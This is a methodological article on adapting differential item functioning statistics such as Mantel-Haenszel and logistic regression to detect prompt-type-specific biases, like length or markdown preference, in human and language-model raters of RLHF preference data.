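# Detecting context-specific rater bias in preference data with differential item functioning methods

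## What differential item functioning is and how it applies to raters

In educational testing, a question shows differential item functioning (DIF) when equally able examinees from different groups have different chances of answering it correctly. Testing organisations use statistical methods to screen their questions for DIF. The same methods may be useful for studying how people and language models judge the quality of AI responses. A rater may judge well when the prompt asks for code but favour whichever response is longer or sounds kinder when it asks for medical advice. This rater corresponds to a test question that shows DIF, with coding and medical prompts as the two groups.

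### How developers collect and use preferences

Many tasks that people give language models have no single correct answer. Nobody can mark a poem as correct, but most readers can say which of two poems they prefer, and developers collect many such comparisons. In *Lecture 8* of a course on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF, training a model on people's judgments of its output), Lambert shows that the format of these judgments varies widely. Early work at Anthropic used an eight-point scale that forced a choice, Chatbot Arena (a public site where visitors compare models) allowed ties, and some products collect only a thumbs up or down. Most developers then reduce each comparison to one chosen and one rejected response.

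NVIDIA's HelpSteer3-Preference is among the better documented preference datasets. Three to five annotators judged each pair of responses on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), with a sentence or two of justification (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). The 40,476 samples fall into four subsets: general, science and engineering, code, and multilingual prompts.

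From such data developers train a reward model, a program that gives any response a single number for quality, so that its numbers predict the raters' choices. The usual link between the numbers and the choices is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, which is simplest to write in logits. The logit of a probability p is the natural logarithm of its odds:

logit(p) = ln[p / (1 − p)]

A probability of 50% is 0 logits, 73% is about 1 and 88% about 2. In the Bradley-Terry model, the logit of the probability that a rater prefers response A to response B equals the difference between their qualities, q:

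logit P(A preferred to B) = q(A) − q(B)

The formula has no term for the rater, so anything that influenced the choice counts as quality, whether it was accuracy or bullet points. Developers then tune the language model towards responses with high reward scores. Lambert warns that systematic biases pass from the data into the model, where heavy optimisation amplifies them.

Preferences are also used to rank finished models, and language models do much of this judging because they are cheaper and faster than people. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites an early finding that strong model judges agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time on general chat. Ignoring the rater is a problem here too. According to *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026), the common evaluation methods treat ratings as direct proxies for quality, although ratings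 also depend on the rater's behaviour and the item's difficulty.

### What an agreement rate can miss

Raters are usually checked by their agreement with other raters. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, criticises the adoption of model judges on agreement statistics alone, and simple arithmetic supports the criticism. Suppose that one prompt in twenty asks for medical advice. A rater who matches the expert's choice on 85% of the other prompts but only 50% of the medical ones, which is no better than chance, still reaches 83% overall, a figure few people would question.

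Biases in opposite directions can also cancel out in an average. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five language models pairs of responses with the same content, one in markdown (headings, bullet points, bold type) and one in plain prose, so an unbiased judge should have called each pair a tie. The bias score was the share of verdicts for markdown minus the share for prose. OpenAI's GPT-4o averaged +0.10, close to neutral, but scored +0.40 on factual questions and −0.45 on creative writing. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 averaged +0.68, but it chose markdown every time on mathematics (+1.00) and had no net preference on creative writing (0.00). Each topic score rests on only 20 verdicts over ten questions, and Soumik ran the experiments between April and June 2025 on models that have since been replaced. Claude's gap between topics is still hard to attribute to chance, though GPT-4o's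 is less certain.

A bias that raters share is even harder to notice, because it raises their agreement. Such biases are fairly likely. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's public site for comparing models, warns that voters may rely on length, tone or formatting, and that such effects are difficult to remove at collection because they often reflect general habits of human judgment. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues kept only the three most similar annotations for each sample, and dropped the sample if even those three were more than two points apart. After this filtering, the weighted Cohen's kappa (a measure of agreement that allows for chance, and on which 1 is perfect) was 0.890 overall and at least 0.857 in every subset. The filtering would tend to remove an annotator's ratings as outliers if that annotator alone was biased on one kind of prompt, but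 it would keep the ratings of a panel that shared the bias, and their kappa would be high.

### DIF, impact and bias

DIF methods replace the overall figure with a comparison of like with like. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2002), in *Different Kinds of DIF*, give the formal requirement. Let X be the answer to an item, T the trait that the item should measure, and V the examinee's group. The item is free of DIF if

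P(X = x | T = t, V = v) = P(X = x | T = t)

for every answer x, trait level t and group v. To someone who already knows an examinee's level of the trait, the group adds nothing to the prediction of the answer. If the equality fails for any combination, the item has DIF. For a rater, X is the verdict, T the latent quality of the response (its real but unobserved merit) and V the type of prompt.

Impact, unlike DIF, is a real difference between the groups in the trait itself. If language models write better code than poetry, a fair rater will give code higher scores, and there is impact without DIF. Raw scores cannot separate the two. In the general, science and code subsets of HelpSteer3-Preference, the ratings cluster around −2 and +2, while in the multilingual subset they cluster around 0. Wang and colleagues suggest that the multilingual annotators, who came from a different vendor, may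 hedge more. They also suggest that the multilingual prompts may have been easier, so that the responses really did differ less in quality, which would be impact. Deciding between these explanations would require comparing pairs with equal gaps in quality, and it would help if annotators from both vendors had judged some of the same pairs.

Zumbo (2007), in *Three Generations of DIF Analyses*, uses "item impact" for DIF that arises from true differences in ability, whereas Borsboom and colleagues treat impact and DIF as separate. Their usage is clearer because a difference that disappears after matching is not DIF by the formal definition.

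Zumbo recounts how testing specialists, working in a highly politicised climate, came to separate DIF from item bias, although Borsboom and colleagues treat the terms as synonyms. DIF became the neutral statistical term, and bias the term for a difference whose cause is irrelevant to what the test should measure. Briggs, in the tutorial *Differential Item Functioning*, accordingly calls DIF a necessary but not sufficient condition for item bias. After a statistical test flags an item, someone who knows the subject has to decide whether the cause is legitimate.

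Whether a preference between AI responses counts as DIF depends heavily on what quality includes. The two responses in each of Soumik's pairs had the same content, so if quality means content, a preference for markdown that is total in mathematics and absent in creative writing is DIF. But headings and lists may make a technical answer easier to read, as Soumik acknowledges, and if quality includes readability, part of the preference is justified. Two people who compared 30 of the pairs chose markdown 57% of the time, while four of the five models chose it 73% to 97% of the time on the same pairs. This suggests that the models have a general bias toward markdown, but the check is too small to show whether their preference in mathematics is bias.

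DIF can also come from the rater's frame of reference. Borsboom and colleagues imagine a questionnaire that measures height and includes the item "I would do well on a basketball team". A woman and a man of the same height may answer differently, because she compares herself with women and he compares himself with men. The item has DIF as a measure of absolute height, but not as a measure of height relative to one's own sex. Similarly, a rater who gives a poem four out of five may mean "good for a poem by a language model". This does little harm if developers only compare scores on the same prompt, but it misleads them if they pool the scores of poems and programs.

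### Uniform and non-uniform DIF

Suppose a rater accepts or rejects each response and is more likely to accept better ones. If we model the rater with the curve Briggs uses for test items, the logit of the probability of acceptance is a × (q − b). Here q is the response's quality, b is the quality at which that probability is 50%, and a is the steepness of the curve, or how sharply the rater distinguishes good responses from bad. We use coding prompts as the reference group, which is the standard of comparison, and medical prompts as the focal group, which is the group being examined.

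Uniform DIF shifts the whole curve. With Briggs's values, the steepness is 1.2 for both groups, while b is 0 for coding prompts and 0.8 for medical ones. The rater accepts 50% of the coding responses and 28% of the medical ones at quality 0, and 92% and 81% at quality 2. The gap in percentage points narrows as both curves approach 100%, but the DIF is called uniform because the gap in logits is 0.96 at every level of quality.

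Non-uniform DIF changes in size or direction with quality. Briggs's example keeps b at 0 for both groups and sets the steepness to 1.5 for one and 0.6 for the other:

| Quality of the response | Accepted, coding prompts | Accepted, medical prompts |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 18% | 35% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| +1 | 82% | 65% |

A rater might be too lenient on poor responses to medical prompts and too harsh on good ones. If response quality is spread evenly around 0, the rater accepts half of the responses in each prompt group, so comparing averages would not reveal the bias. This is non-uniform DIF, which Zumbo describes as an interaction between group and ability, whereas uniform DIF is a main effect of group. Briggs notes that most detection methods mainly detect uniform DIF. This is a problem for preference data because a rater who lacks knowledge of a subject would plausibly produce non-uniform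 DIF.

### Putting the rater in the place of the item

An item and a rater both turn a quality that nobody can observe directly into a score. Just as an examinee answers many items, many raters can judge the same response. The middle column of the table follows this analogy. The right-hand column shows another way to apply DIF to preference data, in which annotators take the place of examinees.

| Educational test | Raters across prompt types | Prompts across annotator groups |
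|---|---|---|
| Item | Rater | Prompt |
| Examinee | Response, or pair of responses | Annotator |
| Examinee's group | Prompt type | Annotator's demographic group |
| Ability | Latent quality of the response | Annotator's own attitude or values |
| Test score | Estimate of the response's quality | Annotator's overall position across prompts |
| Does the item treat equally able examinees differently? | Does the rater judge equally good responses differently when the prompt type changes? | Do annotators with the same views answer a prompt differently if they come from different groups? |

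Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*, recommend the kind of DIF analysis in the right-hand column. Their example is the word "helpful", which one annotator takes to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. If these readings follow demographic lines, an average over the groups mixes answers to different questions. Finding this is useful, but it would not show a developer that a particular rater judges code well and medical advice badly. That requires the analysis in the middle column, which is the focus from here on. Their observation that repeating the question does not expose the problem applies to both kinds, since a rater who always prefers the longer medical answer will pass every consistency test.

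The analogy is weaker for the test score. Briggs's worked example matches 1,500 students on their total scores over 31 questions. HelpSteer3-Preference has only three to five annotators per pair, so any estimate of quality based on their verdicts alone is much rougher and may contain the bias under investigation.

Testing specialists call DIF in raters differential rater functioning (DRF). *A sequential approach to detecting differential rater functioning* (Wind, 2023) defines it as rater severity that is systematically related to irrelevant characteristics of the students, after controlling for their achievement. For example, a rater shows DRF by marking boys' essays more harshly than girls' essays of the same standard. Eckes describes DRF as conceptually similar to DIF across groups of examinees. When raters judge AI responses, the prompt type takes the place of the student's sex.

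Severity here means a rater's tendency to give lower scores than others to the same work. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, estimate it for language models with the many-facet Rasch model, which puts the quality of the work, the difficulty of each criterion and the severity of each rater on one logit scale. For a single accept-or-reject criterion, with its difficulty set to zero, the model reduces to

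logit P(rater j accepts response n) = q(n) − s(j)

where s(j) is the severity of rater j. If one rater accepts a response with a probability of 73%, a colleague who is one logit more severe accepts it with a probability of 50%. A rater may be very severe and show no DRF, so long as the severity is the same everywhere. DRF means that s(j) changes with the prompt type. When the rater chooses between two responses to one prompt, even a changed severity lowers both alike and drops out of the comparison, so choices reveal less about a rater than scores do.

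Three families of methods can test for such differences. The Mantel-Haenszel procedure groups responses into bands of similar quality and compares the odds of a favourable verdict between prompt types within each band. Holland and Thayer (1986) proposed it for studying DIF in *Differential Item Functioning and the Mantel-Haenszel Procedure*. Logistic regression predicts the verdict from estimated quality and tests whether adding prompt type, alone or in combination with quality, improves the prediction. Item response models estimate response quality and rater behaviour together, then compare a rater's curve or severity between prompt types.

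## What a choice between two responses can reveal about a rater

These methods all use raters' verdicts, which in most preference data are choices between two responses to the same prompt. Such a choice can reveal some of a rater's biases, but not severity.

### Why severity cancels

Suppose that the value rater j puts on response A, apart from random error, is

u(j, A) = q(A) − s(j) − d(j, t)

Here q(A) is the quality of the response, s(j) is the rater's general severity, and d(j, t) is the rater's additional severity on prompts of type t. All three terms affect the score when the rater judges A alone. When the rater compares A with B, another response to the same prompt, only the difference between the two values counts:

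u(j, A) − u(j, B) = q(A) − q(B)

Both severity terms occur in each value, so the subtraction removes them.

Suppose two medical responses have qualities of 1.5 and 0.5 logits. A rater with no severity of either kind accepts the better one 82% of the time and the worse one 62% of the time. A second rater, one logit harsher on medical prompts, accepts them 62% and 38% of the time. If we ask both raters to choose between the two responses, each prefers the better one 73% of the time, and we could not distinguish the raters however many more choices we collected.

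Louis Thurstone noticed in 1927 that a judge in a generous mood sees a little more merit than usual in both of two handwriting specimens. Andrich (1978), in *Relationships Between the Thurstone and Rasch Approaches to Item Scaling*, added a term for this mood to Thurstone's equations and showed that it cancels out in the comparison, whatever the distribution of moods among the judges. Andrich's analysis also shows that single ratings hold more information than choices, because an analyst can derive comparisons free of a rater's severity from single ratings but cannot recover that severity from comparisons. Among cases where a rater accepts one of two responses and rejects the other, the odds that the accepted one is A depend only on q(A) − q(B), as in the Bradley-Terry model.

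To check whether their grades meant the same thing, British examining boards used to ask judges whether each script (a candidate's exam work) was above, at or below a grade boundary. The result depended on the judges' personal standards, so the boards switched to asking which of two scripts was better (Bramley, 2007, *Paired Comparison Methods*).

The two scripts came from different boards with different question papers, and this changes the algebra. If A answers a medical prompt and B a coding prompt, the general severity s(j) still cancels but the additional severity does not:

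u(j, A) − u(j, B) = q(A) − q(B) − [d(j, medical) − d(j, coding)]

In the exam studies, a judge's favouritism towards their own board would also remain in the comparisons. Most studies prevented this by not giving judges scripts from their own board. Two studies that did give judges these scripts found no significant favouritism, according to Bramley, but did not report the statistics. Comparisons across prompt types could reveal a rater's harshness on medical prompts, but would be harder to judge. The judges in one exam study had to "make a mental allowance for differences in specific questions", and a rater comparing a diagnosis with a program would have to allow for much more. The analyst would also need to know how much the two responses really differed in quality.

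A reward model learns the same thing from the harsh rater's choices as from the fair rater's, so the lost information does not matter for training one. The harshness matters if the rater also gives scores, for example to decide whether a medical answer is good enough to show to a user.

### The biases that survive

A bias survives the subtraction if it depends on something that differs between the two responses. A rater who is harsh only on medical answers without a disclaimer will favour the answer that has one. We can add such effects to the Bradley-Terry model:

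logit P(A preferred to B) = a × [q(A) − q(B)] + γ × [f(A) − f(B)] + h

The coefficient a is the rater's sensitivity to quality, which the ordinary model fixes at 1. The rater gives weight γ to a feature f of the response, such as its length. If A is the response shown first, h is the advantage of that position. Each of a, γ and h may vary by rater and by prompt type, and a rater shows DRF if any of them changes with the prompt type.

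*Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* fits a model of this kind to verdicts from MT-Bench, a benchmark of multi-turn questions. The weight on a standardised measure of length was 0.163. The average position effect was −0.165, so the average judge would choose the second of two equally good responses 54% of the time. The standard deviation of this effect across judges was 0.337, so a judge one standard deviation above the average would favour the first response. The model has no terms for the type of question, so one cannot tell from these estimates whether a judge's biases change with the subject.

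Suppose the longer of two responses is worse by 0.5 logits and position has no effect. A rater with a sensitivity of 1 who gives length no weight chooses the longer response 38% of the time. If the responses differ in length by one unit and the rater gives length a weight of 0.8, the logit rises from −0.5 to 0.3, and the rater chooses the longer, worse response 57% of the time. The table compares this rater with one who ignores both length and quality.

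| Quality of the longer response minus the shorter | Chooses the longer: no bias | Chooses the longer: length weight 0.8 | Chooses the longer: no sensitivity to quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12% | 23% | 50% |
| −0.5 | 38% | 57% | 50% |
| +0.5 | 62% | 79% | 50% |
| +2 | 88% | 94% | 50% |

A preference for length and an inability to judge quality both make a rater choose the longer response more often when it is worse. An analyst can tell the two faults apart only with pairs in which the longer response is better, because a preference for length still makes the rater choose it more often, while an inability to judge quality makes the rater choose it less often.

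### Why the outcome needs a direction

In an ordinary DIF analysis, the favourable outcome is obvious, such as a correct answer or a passing essay. "Chose A" is not a favourable outcome if the letters are arbitrary. When a dataset assigns them at random, the longer response is A in about half the pairs, so the rater with the length weight of 0.8 and an unbiased rater both choose A half the time on medical prompts. A test for uniform DIF in the outcome "chose A" would find nothing, because it detects a constant preference for one letter, and no one would expect raters to have that bias.

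The remedy is to define the outcome by a property of the responses. If A is always the longer response and f marks only which one is longer, then f(A) − f(B) is always 1 and γ is a constant in the equation. A rater whose γ is 0 on coding prompts and 0.8 on medical prompts shows uniform DIF in the outcome "chose the longer response", because the gap between the two prompt types is 0.8 logits at every difference in quality. If a differs between prompt types, the DIF is non-uniform. For position bias, the outcome should be "chose the response shown first", which makes h the constant. Where one response is known to be correct, "chose the correct response" measures how reliably the rater recognises it.

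A way of scoring choices that reveals one bias may hide another. Suppose the correct response is better by 1 logit in every pair and longer in half of them. An unbiased rater chooses it 73% of the time. A rater with a length weight of 0.8 chooses it 86% of the time when it is longer and 55% when it is shorter, or 70% overall, and a drop of three percentage points is easy to miss. If we instead score the same choices by whether the rater chose the longer response, the rate is 65% for the biased rater and 50% for the unbiased one.

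Response order can bias the results whichever outcome the analyst uses. In the MT-Bench data, claude-v1 appeared second far more often than first, while llama-13b appeared mostly first, so a general preference for the second response affected their rankings. An imbalance that differs between prompt types could also produce false DRF. If the longer medical response usually came second and the longer coding response usually came first, a rater with the same preference for the second position on all prompts would appear to favour longer responses on medical prompts. Randomising the order within each prompt type prevents this.

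### Estimating a weight for each rater

Several models let the coefficients depend on the rater. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) gives each rater a separate weight for a feature that the analyst names in advance. It extends direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on choices without a separate reward model. Only pairs in which one response has the feature and the other lacks it help to estimate the weight. Other pairs provide information only about quality.

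Ferrara and colleagues prove that choices determine how the annotators' weights differ, provided that enough annotators have judged the same informative pairs to link the whole panel. The average weight remains undetermined, because the predicted choices stay the same if we raise the quality of every long response by some amount and lower every annotator's length weight by the same amount.

Their paper does not discuss what this means for DRF. Medical and coding prompts have different responses, so we can make that adjustment separately for each prompt type. From choices alone, we can tell that a rater's length weight is 0.8 above the panel's average on medical prompts and equal to the average on coding prompts. But we cannot tell from them how the average differs between the two prompt types, so we need outside evidence of quality to detect a bias that all the raters share.

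The estimate also fails for a rater who always chooses the response with the feature, because the best-fitting weight is then infinite. In Soumik's experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 chose markdown every time on mathematics, which is strong evidence of a preference but puts no upper limit on its size.

To test the method, Ferrara and colleagues simulated 60 annotators with known biases towards names that signalled gender or race. Ordinary DPO moved a model from an even balance to a probability of 0.96 for the favoured kind of name, and the adjusted method removed 81% to 95% of that shift. On MultiPref, a dataset with real annotators, it removed about half of the increase in response length that DPO caused. These results concern the trained model, so they support the correction as a whole more than the estimate for any one annotator. The weights also do not vary by prompt type.

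Estimating a weight for each rater and prompt type would take far more data. MultiPref has 30,847 judgments by 227 annotators, or about 136 each, and dividing these by prompt type and discarding uninformative pairs would leave fewer for each estimate. It is also one of the few public datasets that identify annotators. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) also notes that rater identities are not reliably available. It hypothesizes, without presenting data, that stress changes what raters reward during a long annotation job. By the algebra above, stress would alter a rater's choices if it made warm answers more attractive, but not if it only made the rater harsher on everything.

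Bramley describes a simpler check. The analyst fits one ordinary model to everyone's choices and subtracts the predicted probability of each choice from the actual outcome, 1 or 0. Averaging these residuals by judge shows who makes surprising choices, and averaging them over a subset, such as male judges on male candidates' work, can show a particular bias. The analyst could take the same average for one rater's choices of the longer response on medical prompts. In all this work the analyst chooses the groups beforehand, whereas tree methods search the data for groups whose parameters differ.

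### DIF in forced-choice questionnaires

Psychologists face the same cancellation in personality tests. In a forced-choice questionnaire, people rank a block of statements, often three, by how well each describes them. They can't claim every desirable trait, which makes faking harder. In the usual model, each statement has a utility that depends on the person's traits, and the person ranks the statement with the highest utility first.

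*Detecting DIF in Forced-Choice Assessments* explains that DIF in such a test is a property of the block, not of any one statement. Rankings depend only on differences in utility, so the analyst has to fix the average utility of one statement in each block before estimating the others. If one group finds all three statements more attractive by the same amount, its rankings do not change. When groups rank a block differently, the analyst cannot tell from that block alone whether one statement gained appeal or the other two lost it.

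The same paper describes Mantel-Haenszel and logistic regression as unsuitable for these tests because both assume that an item measures one trait, while a block usually mixes several. This objection is weaker for AI preferences, because a choice with a defined direction is a single yes-or-no outcome, and matching on the difference in overall quality may be enough. But the objection still applies if accuracy and kindness are separate qualities and raters rightly weigh them differently on medical and coding prompts.

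In simulations, detection can work well when the analyst knows which statements or blocks are free of DIF. Stark, Joo and Lee (2020), in *Detecting DIF in Multidimensional Forced Choice Measures*, used such blocks as the anchor and detected the biased blocks more than 95% of the time in most conditions. Qiu and Wang (2021), in *Assessment of differential statement functioning in ipsative tests with multidimensional forced-choice items*, compared three ways of fixing the scale. When the test contained any biased statement, only the method that relied on statements chosen as free of bias was accurate.

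In *Advancing Validity Evidence and Methodology for Forced-Choice Assessment*, Plantz (2024) tested how the method performs when anchor blocks have DIF. The average false-alarm rate was 4.3% with a clean anchor, 8.2% when half of the anchor blocks had DIF and 35.1% when all of them did. The detection rate rose slightly too, from 55.6% to 61.8%, but a method that flags a third of the sound blocks is of little use. Unequal group sizes also lowered the detection rate. In one five-trait condition with a clean anchor and small DIF, the method detected 52% of the biased blocks with two groups of 500 people and 17% with groups of 750 and 250.

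Both groups in these studies rank the same blocks, so the closest parallel in preference data is comparing annotator groups who judge the same prompts. A pair of AI responses belongs to only one prompt type, so the detection rates do not carry over directly to comparisons between prompt types. Unequal group sizes would probably still make bias harder to detect, since medical prompts may be a small minority of a dataset.

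### Ratings, choices and graded preferences

Many developers also ask raters how much better the preferred response is. A graded preference is still a comparison, so severity cancels as before, but raters can also differ in how they use the scale. Exam researchers found that judges differ in how broadly they interpret the middle category, "same standard", and called this the "zero width" problem. Bramley notes that a wide enough middle category practically guarantees that a study will find no differences between boards. None of the paired-comparison studies of exam boards allowed ties, and some told undecided judges to toss a coin.

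| What may change with the prompt type | Single ratings | Choices | Graded preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Detectable | Cancels | Cancels |
| Sensitivity to quality | Detectable | Detectable | Detectable |
| Weight on a feature | Detectable | Detectable if the responses differ on it | Detectable if the responses differ on it |
| Position effect | Does not arise | Detectable | Detectable |
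| Use of the scale | Detectable | Does not arise | Detectable |

"Detectable" here assumes a sound estimate of quality from elsewhere.

A rater's tendency to declare ties still affects the data after the ties are discarded. Suppose A is better than B by 1 logit, and a rater reports a preference only when the perceived difference passes a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5 logits, the rater prefers A 62% of the time and B 18%, and calls the rest ties. With a threshold of 1.5 logits, the shares are 38% and 8%. After the analyst drops the ties, A wins 77% of the remaining comparisons with the lower threshold and 83% with the higher one. A rater who declares ties more readily on medical prompts would therefore appear more sensitive to quality there. This matters for data such as HelpSteer3-Preference, whose multilingual ratings cluster around the middle of the scale.

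Offering more than two grades of preference can still be worthwhile. Plantz summarises a study by Zhang, Luo and Li (2023) that compared forced-choice questionnaires with two, four and five response options. The five-option version was the most reliable, and every forced-choice version was less susceptible to response styles than the matching rating scale. Schulte (2020) lists severity and a preference for extreme or middle scores among the weaknesses of single ratings. But an analyst may want to measure a rater's severity, and only single ratings can show that a rater considers both responses bad.

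*Accounting for Bias* fits scores and choices to one set of latent abilities and includes a severity term for each judge in the part of the model that handles scores. To detect harshness on medical prompts, an analyst would have to give each judge a separate severity term for each prompt type and collect some ratings of single responses for every type.

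## Mantel-Haenszel and logistic regression tests

The Mantel-Haenszel procedure needs only counts. Nathan Mantel and William Haenszel published it in 1959 for disease studies that compare patients with otherwise similar healthy people. For preference data, we count how often one rater chooses the longer response on each of two prompt types, and compare only response pairs with similar quality gaps. If the rater scores responses one at a time, we can count how often they accept a response, and the same steps test whether their severity differs between the prompt types.

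### Counting verdicts within strata

We first sort the pairs into strata by quality gap, meaning the quality of the longer response minus that of the shorter, using an estimate of quality that does not depend on the rater under test. We then fill in a 2×2 table for each stratum:

| | Chose the longer | Chose the shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Coding prompts (reference) | A | B |
| Medical prompts (focal) | C | D |

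The odds of choosing the longer response are A/B on coding prompts and C/D on medical prompts, so the odds ratio in the stratum is AD/BC. The procedure combines the strata into a common odds ratio, α. With N as the number of judgments in a stratum and Σ as a sum over strata,

α = Σ(AD/N) / Σ(BC/N)

A value of 1 means no difference between the prompt types, and a value below 1 means the rater chooses the longer response more readily on medical prompts. Holland and Thayer describe the method as non-iterative, and an analyst can do the calculation by hand.

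The significance test compares A with E, the count we would expect if prompt type made no difference in that stratum:

E = (A + B)(A + C) / N

V = (A + B)(C + D)(A + C)(B + D) / [N²(N − 1)]

χ² = (|ΣA − ΣE| − ½)² / ΣV

V is the variance of A, and the ½ corrects for treating whole counts as continuous. Without DIF, χ² exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time.

Suppose a rater judges 100 pairs of each prompt type in each of three strata.

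| The longer response is | Coding: chose longer | Medical: chose longer | Odds ratio | AD/N | BC/N | A − E | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worse | 20 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.58 | 7.00 | 12.00 | −5.0 | 9.42 |
| About as good | 50 of 100 | 65 of 100 | 0.54 | 8.75 | 16.25 | −7.5 | 12.28 |
| Better | 80 of 100 | 88 of 100 | 0.55 | 4.80 | 8.80 | −4.0 | 6.75 |
| Sum | 150 of 300 | 183 of 300 | | 20.55 | 37.05 | −16.5 | 28.46 |

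The common odds ratio is 20.55/37.05, or about 0.555. The chi-square is 16²/28.46, or about 9.0, and a value at least this large would arise by chance about three times in a thousand. The manual page for Stata's *difmh* command also gives a formula for the standard error of ln(α), which is 0.19 here, so the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.38 to 0.81.

Odds ratios are hard to picture. Dorans and Holland (1992) report in *DIF Detection and Description* that the Educational Testing Service (ETS) uses Mantel-Haenszel to detect DIF and standardization to describe it. Standardization averages the percentage-point differences across strata, weighting each stratum by its share of the focal group. In the example, the differences are 10, 15 and 8 points, and their weighted average is 11, so the rater chooses the longer response 11 percentage points more often on medical prompts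 than on comparable coding prompts.

### The delta scale and the A, B and C categories

An odds ratio of 0.5 is as large an effect as one of 2, but it looks smaller. ETS therefore converts α to a scale that is symmetrical around zero:

delta = −2.35 × ln(α)

The factor 2.35 is 4/1.7, because dividing logits by 1.7 converts them roughly to standard normal units, and the ETS item difficulty scale has four points per unit. In the example, delta is −2.35 × ln(0.555), or about +1.39.

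The three categories combine the size of delta with its statistical significance. Zieky (2003), in *A DIF Primer*, gives the rules:

| Category | Rule |
|---|---|
| A, little or no DIF | delta does not differ significantly from 0, or its absolute value is below 1.0 |
| B, small to moderate DIF | everything that falls in neither A nor C |
| C, the greatest DIF | the absolute value of delta is at least 1.5 and significantly greater than 1.0 |

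A delta of 1.0 is 0.43 logits and a delta of 1.5 is 0.64 logits. If a rater chooses the longer response 50% of the time on coding prompts, these shifts raise the rate on comparable medical prompts to 60% and 65%. If the rate on coding prompts is 90%, the medical rates rise only to 93% and 94%.

Our rater falls into category B, but the standard error of delta is 0.45, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5 to 2.3. With that standard error, delta would have to reach about 1.74 for a one-sided test at the 5% level to place the rater in category C. An analyst who acted only on category C would therefore miss a good deal of bias. *A Review of ETS Differential Item Functioning Assessment Procedures* (Zwick, 2012) found that this rule often has low detection rates even in large samples.

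In the ETS convention described by Zieky, a negative delta means that the item is harder for the focal group, so our positive delta means that the rater is more likely to choose the longer response on medical prompts. Published guides are inconsistent about the direction of the odds ratio. The formula in Stata's manual has the reference group's correct answers in the numerator, as ours does, so a ratio above 1 should favour the reference group, but the accompanying text describes it as favouring the focal group. Briggs describes the direction both ways in the same tutorial. It is safest to check the raw percentages in one or two strata before naming the prompt type on which a rater favours length.

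### A difference in raw rates without DIF

Now suppose the rater behaves identically on both prompt types, but the longer response is more often the better one on medical prompts.

| The longer response is | Coding: chose longer | Medical: chose longer | Rate for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse | 20 of 100 | 10 of 50 | 20% |
| About as good | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 50% |
| Better | 80 of 100 | 120 of 150 | 80% |
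| All pairs | 150 of 300 (50%) | 180 of 300 (60%) | |

The raw rates differ by ten points, which would be significant in a test that ignored quality (p ≈ 0.02). But the odds ratio is 1 in every stratum, so the common odds ratio is also 1 and delta is 0. The difference is impact, because the rater chose longer responses more often on medical prompts only because they were more often the better ones.

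This only works if the strata are narrow enough. If we merge the first two, the rater appears to choose the longer response 35% of the time on coding prompts and 40% on medical prompts. Delta rises to 0.34, although the rater has not changed, because the longer response is worse in a smaller share of the merged stratum's medical pairs than of its coding pairs. Linacre and Wright (1989), in *Mantel-Haenszel DIF and PROX are Equivalent!*, object to the procedure on similar grounds. In their example, combining two strata that each have an odds ratio of 4 produces an odds ratio of 5, so the result depends partly on where the analyst draws the boundaries.

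A very narrow stratum may contain only one prompt type, or only pairs in which the rater made the same choice, and then it contributes nothing. The Winsteps measurement software help page *Mantel and Mantel-Haenszel DIF statistics* describes narrow strata as more sensitive to small differences but more wasteful of data, and wide strata as more robust. With a few hundred judgments from one rater, it seems sensible to try several widths and to distrust a result that depends on one of them.

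### Logistic regression

Logistic regression avoids the boundaries by treating quality as a continuous variable. Let x be the quality gap, and let g be 0 for coding prompts and 1 for medical prompts. The full model is

logit P(chose the longer) = β₀ + β₁x + β₂g + β₃xg

For this outcome, β₀ is the rater's preference for length on coding prompts, and β₁ is the rater's sensitivity to quality on those prompts. β₂ is the change in the preference for length from coding to medical prompts when the two responses are equally good, and β₃ is the change in sensitivity to quality. DIF is uniform if β₂ differs from 0 and β₃ is 0, and non-uniform if β₃ differs from 0.

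The analyst fits three models, each of which contains the one before:

1. quality only (β₀ and β₁)
2. quality and prompt type (adding β₂)
3. quality, prompt type and their interaction (adding β₃)

The usual comparison is the likelihood-ratio test. If L is the probability that a fitted model gives to the observed choices, the statistic is

G² = 2 × [ln L(larger model) − ln L(smaller model)]

The test for uniform DIF compares models 1 and 2, and the test for non-uniform DIF compares models 2 and 3. Each comparison adds one coefficient, so the 5% threshold is again 3.84. A joint test for both kinds of DIF compares models 1 and 3, with a threshold of 5.99. In the simulations in *Three Statistical Testing Procedures in Logistic Regression* (Paek, 2009), the separate tests consistently detected DIF somewhat better than the joint test.

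If we code the three strata of the first example as −1, 0 and 1, the test for uniform DIF gives G² = 9.7 and the test for non-uniform DIF gives 0.03. The estimate of β₂ is 0.59 logits, the same size as ln(α) from the Mantel-Haenszel table. The two methods agree closely because, as Paek explains, the Mantel-Haenszel chi-square is almost identical to the score test, a standard test of β₂, when the model has a separate intercept for each stratum. They also agree on real test data. For the mathematics question with the largest DIF in Briggs's tutorial, delta was −1.45, and the logistic tests gave 18.5 for uniform DIF and 0.002 for non-uniform DIF.

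A third standard test, the Wald test, divides a coefficient by its standard error. Software prints it automatically, but it performed worst of the three in Paek's simulations. Paek also cites earlier work showing that the Wald statistic can shrink as the true effect becomes very large. This is a serious fault when a rater makes the same choice every time, as Claude Sonnet 4 did on mathematics. The estimate and its standard error then both grow without limit, so the Wald test may miss the effect, but the likelihood-ratio test still works.

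Logistic regression also lets the analyst add other variables, such as response order, which is important for preference data. A term for whether the longer response came first removes the false DRF that arises when order and prompt type are related. In a Mantel-Haenszel analysis, we would have to split every stratum in two to make the same correction.

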